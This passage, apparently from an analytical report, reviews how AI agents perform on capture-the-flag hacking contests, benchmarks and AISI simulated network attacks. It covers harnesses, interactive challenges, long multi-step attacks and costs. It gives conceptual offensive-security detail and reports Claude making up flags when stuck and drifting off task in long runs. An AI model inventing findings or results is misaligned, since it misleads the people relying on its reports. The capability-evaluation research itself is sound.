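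These results suggest that agents are reasonably good at web challenges when the harness suits them, but they don't show that web challenges as a group are easy. In that study, Claude Code and the purpose-built agents had trouble with the same types of weakness, which suggests that a different harness wouldn't have helped much.

### Why studies rank the categories differently

*CTFusion* (2026) ranks cryptography and forensics lowest among the challenge types. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, using two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. D-CIPHER divides the work among several agents. Each pairing of model and harness had three attempts at each challenge.

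| Category | University contest | *CTFusion* on NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 50% | 10% |
| Forensics | 44% | 5% |
| Other or miscellaneous | 28% | 27% |
| Web | 21% | 18% |
| Reverse engineering | 17% | 18% |
| Binary exploitation | Not tested | 11% |

The two studies report similar results for web, reverse engineering and miscellaneous challenges, but very different results for cryptography and forensics. The percentages in *CTFusion* imply that its benchmark had 14 forensics challenges and that no combination solved more than one of them.

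Newer models probably don't fully explain the gap. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 came out later than the models on the benchmark, but better models should have raised the scores in the other categories too. In the university contest, Haiku 3.5, a small model from the same generation as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 3 of 12 attempted cryptography challenges across the four harnesses and 4 of 16 in forensics, well above the benchmark's averages. The university's cryptography and forensics challenges were therefore probably easier for models than those in NYU CTF Bench, which come from CSAW contests between 2017 and 2023. The university contest had only seven challenges in the two categories, so a few unusually easy ones would be enough to account for much of the gap.

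The available tools may explain some of the rest. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, from April 2026, tested ten models from seven providers on all 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest solve rate. Running the agents on Kali Linux, which had more than 100 security tools preinstalled, raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points compared with Ubuntu, a general-purpose system. Forensics relies heavily on specialised programs for opening disk images and recovering files, so an agent without them could fail even with the right approach. In the same study, giving agents tips for the category of challenge often made their results worse, so a lack of knowledge about the category was apparently not what limited them.

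Differences between models matter more over longer periods. *CyberEvolver* (2026) calculates that GPT-4 solved 10 of the 200 challenges (5.0%) in the paper that introduced NYU CTF Bench. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* gives later scores of 13.5% for EnIGMA and 19.0% for D-CIPHER. All three scores are far below the 71% that the best configuration achieved in the university contest, which again suggests that the university's challenges were easier.

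The best cryptography score in *AICrypto* was 56%, between the results of the two studies. Its leading models were older than Sonnet 4.5, which solved every university cryptography challenge in three of the four harnesses. But the *AICrypto* challenges included some from expert contests, so a newer model wouldn't necessarily solve them all. A solve rate for cryptography is hard to interpret without knowing the model, the harness and the source of the challenges.

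### Results from newer models

The university contest and the benchmark studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and some of the weaknesses they found may no longer exist. RAND, a US research organisation, had previously found that people with AI assistance almost never solved its more difficult challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved each CTF challenge in under an hour. Reusing the challenges makes the results easier to compare, but the earlier study measured people using AI and the new one measured an agent, so better models may not be the whole reason for the improvement.

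Newer models can still do poorly on a hard set of challenges. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested ten agents on ten challenges and gave partial credit for each checkpoint they reached. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, completing 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the next best model completed 22%.

*AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists a score of 96.3% for GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own set of professional-level CTF challenges. A challenge counts as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. An agent with a one-in-four chance of solving each challenge on any given attempt would score about 97% by this rule, because it would fail all 12 attempts only about 3% of the time (0.75¹²). The score is good evidence that GPT-5.5 can solve nearly all of those challenges at least occasionally, but an agent in a live contest may not have the time or money for 12 attempts at each.

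## Why are interactive challenges harder for agents?

In the 2025 contests, agents generally did worse on interactive challenges, in which the player exchanges messages with a running service, program or browser, than on challenges supplied entirely as files. Sometimes the harness couldn't carry out the exchange, sometimes the model lost track of the changing state, and sometimes the agent never noticed the weakness. A new tool can fix the harness, but it won't help an agent that is looking for the wrong kind of flaw.

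### When the harness gets in the way

The simplest kind of harness waits for each command to finish before it returns the output. This works well for a script that decrypts a file, but a program that prompts for a name and waits for input doesn't finish, so the harness waits until a time limit ends the program. The model then receives an error message and loses any progress it had made inside the program. For the model to interact with the program, the harness has to keep it open between the model's turns, return each piece of output as it arrives and pass the model's replies back to it.

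Remote challenges take more work because the agent may first have to start its own copy of the service and then connect to it. Palisade's harness wasn't built for this, which is a good explanation for its agents' failures on the remote challenges at Cyber Apocalypse. But an agent could have solved about 21 of the 62 challenges locally, going by Petrov and Volkov's figures. The Claude Code entry solved five challenges in total, so even if all five were local, it missed about three-quarters of the local ones. Claude Code had solved 19 of 20 local challenges at AI vs. Humans a few days earlier, so the local challenges at Cyber Apocalypse were probably harder, or Palisade put less effort into them.

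The university contest is a better test of the harness, because Tang and colleagues ran the same models in four different harnesses. Its two web challenges required the agent to stay logged in, complete several steps in order and react to changing pages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, only the commercial assistant solved both, while New York University's agent and the Cybench agent solved neither. Tang and colleagues attribute these failures largely to limited support for interactive web sessions. New York University's agent, for example, had a network tool that wasn't designed for such sessions.

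The commercial assistant spent an average of eight minutes and 21 cents on each web challenge. New York University's agent used the same model and spent $2.19 on each, but solved neither. Good tools weren't enough on their own, because the commercial assistant also failed both challenges when it used Claude Haiku 3.5, after more than three hours on each. Human teams found them difficult too. The published solve rates imply that only four teams solved one and two teams solved the other.

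An agent can also fail before its message reaches the service, by writing a command that is malformed or doesn't exist. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a system called STRIATUM-CTF that checks every proposed action and allows only commands it can run. This should prevent some wasted turns, but it can't catch a valid command that is a poor choice.

### The graphical program

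The commercial assistant wasted its budget on a reverse engineering challenge, a graphical Linux program that revealed the flag when the player entered the right password. The program couldn't start without a display, and the assistant treated this as a fault to repair and made no progress on the password.

On the second try, the developers used a mode that let a person watch the agent and step in. Someone with reverse engineering experience intervened three times, first telling the agent to read the program's code instead of trying to run it. When a firewall blocked the agent from downloading a list of common passwords it needed, the person supplied the file. After the agent had checked how the program decrypted the flag, the person suggested looking more widely through the code. The agent then found that the program made thousands of calls to a random number generator. Such a generator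 produces a fixed sequence from a given starting point, so the agent could reproduce every call and recover the flag.

This was only partly a harness failure. The missing display and the firewall were both faults in the environment, but the agent could read the code all along and wouldn't have needed the display if it had made a better decision after the first error. The last hint concerned a part of the program that the agent hadn't examined, so it had nothing to do with interaction.

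Tang and colleagues present the case as an example of problems that are often easier for people. Noticing a dead end may be easier for people, but the challenge as a whole wasn't easy. No autonomous agent solved it, and the solve rates imply that only one human team did. In what appears to be the same challenge, Claude Code and New York University's agent found the password's hash, a scrambled form of it, but couldn't recover the password. Tang and colleagues blame the environment for this too, which conflicts with their conclusion elsewhere in the same analysis that environmental problems didn't affect the agents' performance.

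With human help, the commercial assistant solved two more challenges, which added 800 points and moved it from second place to first. Those points correspond to one easy challenge and one medium one. The other three challenges it had missed, including the hard one, remained unsolved.

In a much larger field, the picoCTF agent that the survey places above the 88th percentile on its own gained about as much from human help. It reached the 94th percentile, which roughly halved the number of teams ahead of it. Neither result shows how much of the help concerned interaction rather than ordinary advice about the challenge.

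### Keeping track of a changing service

Suppose a service holds a secret of 32 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, and answers only yes or no. There are 64³², or 2¹⁹², possible secrets, too many to guess one by one. But if the player can ask about one character at a time, each question can rule out half of the remaining symbols. Asking whether the first character is among the first 32 symbols leaves 32 candidates, and five more questions leave one. The whole secret therefore takes 192 questions, six per character. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because 191 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁹¹ secrets.

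An agent that asks one question per turn has to keep track of 192 results in order. If it misreads one, it discards the half that contains the right symbol and gets the character wrong, and it may not find out until the finished secret fails. At ten seconds a turn, the process takes 32 minutes. Bouchari and colleagues' agents had a limit of 50 steps, which would be enough for eight characters and two questions about the ninth.

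Exchanges are even slower with a chat assistant, because the player has to run each suggested command and paste back the output. In the university contest, this typically took 23 seconds, so 192 exchanges would take about 74 minutes.

The agent can do better by writing a short program that contains the rule for choosing the next question. The program sends all 192 questions and prints only the finished secret. At 20 questions a second, this takes about ten seconds, and the model reads one result instead of 192. The program can also confirm each character with one extra question, which raises the total to 224 but catches mistakes immediately.

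The number of messages therefore matters less than whether the agent can plan in advance how to respond to every possible reply. This example has only two possible replies, and the rule for handling them never changes.

Agents don't always take advantage of this. Bouchari and colleagues gave their agents a tool for running Python programs, but challenges in which a website reveals hidden information only indirectly still led to long exchanges. The growing attack text took up much of the context window, and the agents' reasoning became less consistent from one step to the next. The researchers treat this as a failure to stay coherent over many steps, but it was arguably also a failure to write the right program, which could have kept most of the exchange out of the context window.

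### Interactions that are hard to script

Many web pages contain programs that run in the visitor's browser. An agent that only downloads such a page gets the program's text, which may look very different from what a visitor sees after the program has run. An agent can use browser automation software to click buttons and fill in forms, which lets it script a sequence of pages it already understands. If the site responds unexpectedly, though, the script stops being useful and the model has to look at the new page. Tang and colleagues list multi-step browser tasks among the interactions that commonly broke their agents.

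Agents also have trouble with challenges that depend on timing. A race condition is a flaw that appears only when events happen at almost the same time, as when two withdrawals go through before a bank updates the balance. An agent that sends one request, reads the reply and thinks for several seconds before sending another will never trigger it. A script can send both requests together, but the agent must first suspect that timing matters. Services that make the player wait for some change also caused trouble in the university contest.

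In some challenges, the server's delay in replying is a clue. One high-scoring team in the university contest told its chat assistant that the server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. A person watching the screen can easily notice this, but a model that receives only the text of each reply can't distinguish one that took a tenth of a second from one that took ten seconds. A harness could record the time of every reply, but the model would still have to infer that the delay was deliberate.

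For graphical programs, the harness must show the model an image of the screen and turn its decisions into clicks and key presses. The graphical program in the university contest was unusually favourable to the agent, which could get the answer from the code without opening the window. A game that requires reacting to moving objects would leave the agent much less time for each decision, even with a working display.

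Some challenges require a physical presence that agents lack. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) reports that the top team at the Insomni'hack contest used AI to solve 27 of the 30 challenges. One of the other three was a video game on a console that a player had to operate by hand. Another, Socializer, required players to use social engineering on the organisers in person. The third was about eight gigabytes, and the organisers handed it out physically.

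Macaulay and colleagues see these challenges as a sign of where people still have an advantage. That is a fair reading for contest designers, but the challenges are weak evidence about what models can work out. An agent can't press the buttons on a console, but it might be able to tell a teammate which ones to press. The eight-gigabyte challenge also differs from the other two, because its size would not necessarily stop an agent that had the file locally and could search it with scripts.

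### Weaknesses that agents don't recognise

Bouchari and colleagues tried to find where in a challenge agents fail. They used 30 challenges from a public set of 104 by the security company XBOW. XBOW doesn't publish official solutions, so the researchers solved all 30 by hand to compare their solutions with the agents' reasoning. Their most elaborate system split the work between a planner that explored the site and identified the likely weakness, an executor that attacked it, and an evaluator that could send a poor step back for another try.

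With GPT-5, this system solved 19 of the 30 challenges. It failed to recognise the weakness in seven and failed to exploit it in the other four. When the planner identified the right weakness, which it did in 23 challenges, the system succeeded 83% of the time. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognising the weakness is the main bottleneck.

The details of the four other failures support them. The planner recognised all three challenges that involved cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. The researchers say the executor couldn't complete them because it had no browser to load the page in, so the missing browser probably accounts for three of the four failures. Adding one would have raised the total to 22 at most, and nearly all the remaining failures would have been failures of recognition.

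The agents had particular trouble with flaws in a site's own rules, called business logic flaws. An online shop might, for example, let a customer use a one-time voucher repeatedly. Each request is valid and produces no error, so an agent can find the flaw only if it understands how the shop is supposed to work. The agents tended to search for standard technical mistakes instead. Better tools don't help much with this, because the agent can already send any request and the difficulty is choosing which ones to try.

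The race condition in the set is harder to classify. Bouchari and colleagues say their system couldn't exploit it because it performed one action at a time. But the system could run Python programs, and a single program can send several requests at once. Claude Code could also have worked in parallel, but the researchers say it didn't infer that it needed to. The failure seems to come at least as much from not recognizing the need for parallel requests as from lacking a tool to send them.

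An agent can also recognise a flaw and then fail to exploit it. In one run, the executor working alone had found a way past a site's input filter by its 31st step but never used it. Instead, it searched the site's images for text that looked like a flag until it reached the 50-step limit. It may have moved on partly because it had no browser in which to test the bypass. Successful runs took about 11 steps on average, so the agents rarely won by persisting for a long time.

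Bouchari and colleagues take Claude Code's similar results with Opus 4.5 as a sign of fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. But the matching totals of 19 are not directly comparable, because the researchers ran Claude Code once on each challenge but gave their own systems three attempts and counted any success. The best of those systems solved an average of 17.7 challenges per run, slightly fewer than Claude Code solved in its only run. With two more runs, Claude Code might have passed 19.

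### How much of the difficulty remained in 2026

Newer models soon scored well above 19 out of 30. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on all 104 XBOW challenges. They kept its standard settings, added no special browser or hacking tools, and changed only the model and the spending limit. Each model attempted the full set twice. The table gives the average share solved, including for the challenge types that caused trouble in the earlier study.

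| Type of challenge | Number | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All challenges | 104 | 67.3% | 79.8% | 92.3% |
| Cross-site scripting | 23 | 71.7% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| Command injection (making a site run the attacker's commands) | 11 | 68.2% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Business logic | 7 | 78.6% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| Database injection | 6 | 75.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

GPT-5.5 solved 99 of the 104 challenges in at least one of its two attempts. It missed only five, so it must have solved at least 25 of the 30 that Bouchari and colleagues had used. Whatever kept the earlier agents from solving more than 19 was not a fundamental limit of language models.

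The cross-site scripting results also cast doubt on the importance of the missing browser. Even GPT-5 solved most of these challenges in Codex, which had no dedicated browser tool. Dhakal and colleagues ran the agent on Kali Linux, where it may have found or installed a browser. Alternatively, many of the challenges may not have needed one. The three in the earlier study could also have been unusually difficult.

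Similarly, GPT-5 did better on business logic than on the set as a whole, whereas the agents in the earlier study consistently missed these flaws. One study had only seven such challenges and the other had three, so neither result is strong evidence about business logic in general. Together, they are a good reason not to assume that agents can't find these flaws.

Better models seem to have contributed more to the improvement than specialised tools. Dhakal and colleagues compared Codex with the published results of two systems built for hacking websites. MAPTA, which divides the work among several agents, scored 9.6 percentage points higher than Codex with GPT-5. PentestGPT V2, which adds planning and long-term memory, scored 5.2 points higher with GPT-5.2. Upgrading the unmodified Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25 points. The developers of MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 tested their own systems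 under different conditions, so the 9.6- and 5.2-point gaps are approximate.

The choice of harness still made a difference, even among general coding agents. With GPT-5, Codex averaged 67.3%, compared with 53.4% for OpenCode and 50.0% for Pi. Codex cost more than twice as much per run, but it explored for longer, which gave it more chances to recover from a bad start. It is also OpenAI's own product, so it may work better with OpenAI's models. Adding security instructions lowered its score and raised its costs with both sets tested.

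These comparisons fit the university results fairly well. A harness that can't maintain a session may solve nothing, so giving it a proper terminal makes a large difference. After that, extra tools bring smaller gains, and most further improvement has to come from the model.

GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5 partly because its spending limit was $5 per challenge, compared with $0.75 for GPT-5. But it still solved 89 challenges for $0.75 or less, more than the 81 that GPT-5 solved across both attempts. A more serious concern is that the challenges had been public since at least 2024. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag for each run, so a model couldn't repeat a memorised one, but it might have learned how a particular challenge worked. GPT-5.5's solve rate on new challenges of the same difficulty is probably lower. However, its full clears at BSidesSF suggest that the improvement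 wasn't just memorisation, since those challenges came from a live contest.

Agents also still spend money on dead ends. GPT-5.5 spent an average of $0.44 on a challenge it solved and $3.47 on one it failed, about eight times as much. Dhakal and colleagues explain that most wasted spending comes after an agent has failed to find a workable attack. The commercial assistant had done much the same with its graphical program. A harness can limit the loss by stopping an agent that makes no progress, but it will sometimes stop one that was about to succeed.

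In live contests, Macaulay and colleagues found that agents still struggled in mid-2026 with web challenges involving race conditions, business logic specific to one application, heavily disguised browser code, and attacks that exploit unusual differences in how servers separate one request from the next. They attribute the difficulty to how the system behaves while it is running, and they expect a challenge to become easier for agents once someone publishes a solution.

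This account is less systematic than a benchmark but consistent with the high scores on XBOW. A public set of web challenges is likely to contain familiar versions of these flaws, and an agent that can solve those may still fail on an application unlike any it has seen. Race conditions are the least certain case because Dhakal and colleagues don't report them separately.

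## Why do agents fail on long challenges with many steps?

In a multi-step challenge, each finding depends on the one before it. An agent that is good at single steps can still fail, because missing or forgetting one finding may prevent it from completing the later steps. This happened often in 2025. By the end of 2026, the best models could complete simulated network attacks that would take an expert many hours, so length alone no longer reliably stops them. Most of the evidence for this comes from controlled tests, not from contests against people.

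### How small error rates add up

Suppose a challenge has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of steps right finishes a 32-step challenge only about 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes about 52% of the time.

Retrying each failed step helps even more. If the agent notices every failure and retries once, a step fails only when both tries fail, so the failure rate per step drops from 5% to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). The chance of finishing rises from 19% to 92%. If the agent notices only half of its failures, it finishes about 43% of the time.

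The steps in a real challenge aren't independent. An agent that fails because it doesn't know a technique will probably fail again on the retry. A mistake can also carry forward. If the agent misreads a memory address in step four, the next five steps may fail even if it carries them out correctly.

Steps also differ in difficulty. A chain with 31 nearly certain steps (99.9% each) and one step with a 20% chance has the same 19% chance of finishing as a chain of 32 steps at 95% each. In the first chain, more care on the 31 easy steps would barely raise the chance of finishing.

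Dependence between steps can also help the agent. Suppose half of an agent's runs begin with a sound plan and never fail, while the other half get 90% of steps right. The average is still 95% per step, but about 52% of runs finish, because the failures are concentrated in runs that were unlikely to finish anyway.

Most capture-the-flag challenges have far fewer than 32 steps, but the steps can be much harder. The attack on Jukebooox at the 2025 DEF CON final had four main steps. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish the attack 81% of the time, but an agent with a 60% chance would finish only 13% of the time.

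### What goes wrong in a long run

The most familiar failure is a loop in which the agent forms a wrong hypothesis, its attack fails, and it edits the script instead of reconsidering the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which describes tests with the security firm Pattern Labs, reports that earlier models tended to persist with approaches that had already failed. Claude Opus 4 changed course more readily, but it still had trouble keeping to a long plan when it met an unexpected obstacle. An agent has to drop bad ideas without losing the larger plan, and Opus 4 had apparently improved more at dropping ideas than at keeping to the plan.

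Starting again gets an agent out of a loop but may throw away its progress. In an attack across several machines, the agent needs to remember which machines it controls, which passwords it has found and what it has already ruled out. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* credits Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with keeping track of all this through repeated setbacks. GLM-5.2, a slightly older model, often finished reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack in the same challenges but solved none of them. Good record-keeping wasn't enough on a harder set, where Kimi K3 made some progress but had no verified solves.

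An agent that gets stuck may also make up a flag, and the published flag pattern makes a plausible fake easy to write. In a DEF CON talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, Lucas (2025) lists made-up flags at PlaidCTF among Claude's failures. James Lucassen had written his prompts for AI vs. Humans partly to discourage such guesses.

Inventing a finding partway through a challenge probably harms an agent more than submitting an incorrect flag. In most contests, the scoring system rejects an incorrect flag and the agent can carry on. But no scoring system checks whether the agent has correctly identified the purpose of a function or the version of a server, so the agent may base the rest of its attack on an error.

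Long runs also exceed the model's context window. When the window is nearly full, the harness typically has the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. The summary has to leave things out, and a detail that looks unimportant at the time may be essential hours later. Even if each summary is careful, the losses add up. If each one has a 95% chance of keeping a particular password, there is only about a 60% chance that the password will still be there after ten summaries.

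### Claude's trouble in the cyber defence contests

Two of the clearest examples come from Claude's entries in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), which is a network defence contest rather than a CTF. Claude had to look after the same network for hours, so it couldn't finish one problem, clear its context and start on another.

One server in the Western Regional played an aquarium animation made of text characters whenever anyone logged in, and the harness passed all of it to Claude. Anthropic explains that the animation immediately filled Claude's context, which triggered an automatic summary. A new copy of Claude received the summary but lacked the information that it was trying to log in. Claude never managed to use the server.

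A person would have recognised the animation as a joke and waited for it to end or pressed a key. But we can't infer much about Claude's knowledge of security from this failure. A harness that limited the length of each output would probably have left room in the context for the original task.

Anthropic's researchers told Claude to write a summary of its status and progress to a file whenever it approached the limit of its context window. This generally worked well, but during a qualifying contest Claude eventually drifted into philosophical musing and stopped working. Lucas describes it as turning to security philosophy "when overwhelmed", which is more a description than a tested explanation. Anthropic says it still doesn't fully understand the behaviour, and compares it with other odd behaviour in long sessions, including an "identity crisis" Claude had while running a small business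 for about a month.

Repeated summaries might have contributed. If one summary includes a stray reflection, the next copy of the model treats it as part of the task and may expand on it. Nobody has shown that this happened, and one episode can't establish how common the problem was.

Claude's tools also differed between the two contests. In the qualifier, the researchers accidentally gave it an outdated version of the tool for running commands. For the regional final, they gave it a better one, with an interface closer to what a person sees in a terminal. Anthropic says this helped Claude manage a changing network of many machines coherently. The researchers had copies of Claude specialise in jobs such as strengthening the network or responding to attacks, which presumably left each copy with less to remember.

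### The one-hour estimate from March 2025

Some accounts of AI vs. Humans attribute the agents' only common failure to the number of steps. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), an article about a new Hack The Box product, says that AI teams kept up on simple, one-step problems but that people "far outperformed" them on the final multi-step challenges. The results don't support such a strong claim, because the best agents missed only one challenge. If each of the seven listed agents had the same 14% chance of solving it as a human team, all seven would fail about 35% of the time.

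Petrov and Volkov's data from Cyber Apocalypse, which had many more unsolved challenges, are more useful. They used the 50% time horizon, a measure from the research group METR. It is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI succeeds at 50% of the time. Petrov and Volkov put it at about one hour for agents in March 2025. They write in their abstract that agents could "reliably" solve challenges of that length, which is too strong for a success rate of one in two.

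The human times came from Hack The Box, which starts the clock when a participant downloads a challenge's files or starts its server and stops it when the participant submits the flag. These are elapsed times, so they may include meals, sleep and work on other challenges. The time for each challenge is the median among people who submitted a flag. On hard challenges, these are mostly strong players, so an ordinary player would probably need much longer than the median.

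An agent's measured horizon depends on which human players it is compared with. Suppose an agent solves half the challenges that take experts 30 minutes and casual players two hours. Its horizon is then 30 minutes measured against experts and two hours measured against casual players. Petrov and Volkov repeated the calculation with different shares of the top human teams, and the estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude. Their main chart uses the top 1% of teams, so the "median participant" in their text is probably the median of that group, not of everyone who entered.

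One hour was probably an underestimate even then, given Palisade's unsuitable harnesses and CAI's early stop.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a set of self-contained hacking tasks, six of which it estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit on how much text the model could process.

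These results aren't directly comparable with Petrov and Volkov's. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and had few human times for the six longest. It also notes that AI finds some tasks hard that people do quickly, and the reverse. Still, differences in method can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between half of the one-hour challenges and all of the eight-hour tasks.

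### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI's *The Last Ones* is a closer test of long chains. It simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. To do this, it must map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reverse engineer software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and the harness condenses the context during the run.

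AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI tested a newer version in May. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), added results in July.

| Model | Results published | Average steps, of 32 | Complete runs |
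|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| The most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The joint assessment doesn't name the US models in the last row. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in this simulation, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, so the seven complete runs were probably Sol's.

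Each version of Mythos Preview had only ten runs, so the difference between three and six complete runs could easily be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, *Cooling Tower*, which involves industrial equipment. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the equipment, so its failure gave almost no information about its ability to attack industrial systems. When an earlier step blocks an agent, a long challenge can't test the skills needed for later steps.

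The figures also show that the steps weren't equally hard. If they had been, Mythos Preview, which completed three runs in ten, would have averaged about 18 steps, but it averaged 22. Kimi K3, which completed one run in ten, would have averaged 12, but it averaged 17. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which would correspond to about two complete runs in ten, but it had none. All three got further than their complete runs would predict if the steps were equally hard, which suggests that a few difficult steps, many of them fairly late, stopped most of the failed attempts.

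An agent might stall in a long attack because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it has lost track of the attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that progress through the steps can't show which. On short, separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. In a simulated 32-step attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. That gap is what one would expect if keeping a long attack going is partly a separate ability, but step 12 may instead have required something the short tasks hadn't covered. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has so few of them.

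This environment was easier to attack than a real company's network because AISI had planted a route to the database, nobody defended the machines, and noisy attacks had no penalty. Most of these differences matter less when comparing it with a jeopardy contest, where challenges also have an intended solution and nobody defends the targets. In an attack-defence contest, a human team could repair a weakness while an agent was halfway through exploiting it, and the agent would have to find another way.

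### A network without a planted route

By December 2026, AISI had a much harder simulation, *Zero Energy*, with stronger security and no route deliberately built in for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

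The simulated company had separate networks for its offices, its administrators and its researchers. The models had to recover a scrambled administrator password from the research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. Loops held back earlier agents, but an experiment that can disprove an idea gives an agent a reason to abandon it.

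The result has some important limits. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped part of the intended chain, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. No security team was watching, and OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking requests were off. Perfect records from 11 or 12 runs also don't prove that a model always succeeds. A model with an 80% success rate would complete 12 runs in a row about 7% of the time.

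The gains may not extend to attacks that have to stay hidden. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 52% on evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't compromise fully hardened targets, even though AISI describes *Zero Energy* as hardened. The two organisations probably use different standards for hardening.

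These results make it hard to argue that agents in general can't sustain dozens of dependent steps. But they don't show that the same models would solve every long challenge in an expert CTF. Even a well-protected company network runs software that specialists have studied for years, while the hardest contest challenges may depend on an obscure fact, such as the effect of sound on a hard disk in Jukebooox.

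### What helps

Written notes are the simplest remedy for a full context window. An agent can copy a password into a file exactly and read it again hours later, however many times the harness has summarized the context. Notes can also record failed ideas, which makes it easier to restart without repeating them. But false findings in the notes also carry over after a restart. An agent can reduce that risk by recording the command and output behind each finding, so that the restarted agent can check it.

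Checking results separately raises the share of failures that an agent detects. In the 32-step example, an agent that detected half of its failures finished 43% of the time, compared with 92% for one that detected all of them. The best checks don't rely on the model's assessment of its own work. For example, an agent that appears to have found a password can try to log in with it before planning the next step. A theory about what some code does is harder to test this way. A second model can review the theory, but it may make the same mistake, particularly if it reads the first model's reasoning before looking at the code.

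Fresh attempts help when success varies from run to run, as it did for the agents that raced each other at BSidesSF. CTFs suit this approach because the scoring system immediately confirms which attempt found the real flag. Retrying helps much less when a model fails every time for the same reason. Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern among people in the university contest, where less experienced players kept asking the chat assistant for another answer and rarely got a useful one. A coordinator like the one Veria Labs used can give the next attempt something new to work with.

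A larger token budget lets an agent explore more and recover from more mistakes. Mythos Preview was still making progress on *The Last Ones* when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more. When AISI calculates time horizons, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new models comparable. It says that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, which fits the idea that they waste less of a long run. An older agent stuck in a loop may use the extra tokens only to repeat itself.

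The cost of a long run varies widely by model. AISI puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which also made the least progress of the three. In a live contest, time may be the tighter limit. GPT-6 Astra's median run on *Zero Energy* took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so an agent that slow could make only one attempt in a 48-hour contest unless it ran several in parallel. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, which would allow three attempts in a row.

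## Do benchmark scores predict results in live contests?

Benchmark scores have been a poor guide to how much of a live contest an agent will solve. Palisade's React&Plan agent, which had solved 95% of the InterCode-CTF benchmark, solved 70% of the challenges at AI vs. Humans and 3% at Cyber Apocalypse. Some drop was predictable, because the benchmark drew on picoCTF and the agent's harness was not well suited to remote targets. Published solutions to benchmark challenges can widen the gap, because an agent may remember or look up an answer it couldn't have worked out.

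### How published solutions reach a model

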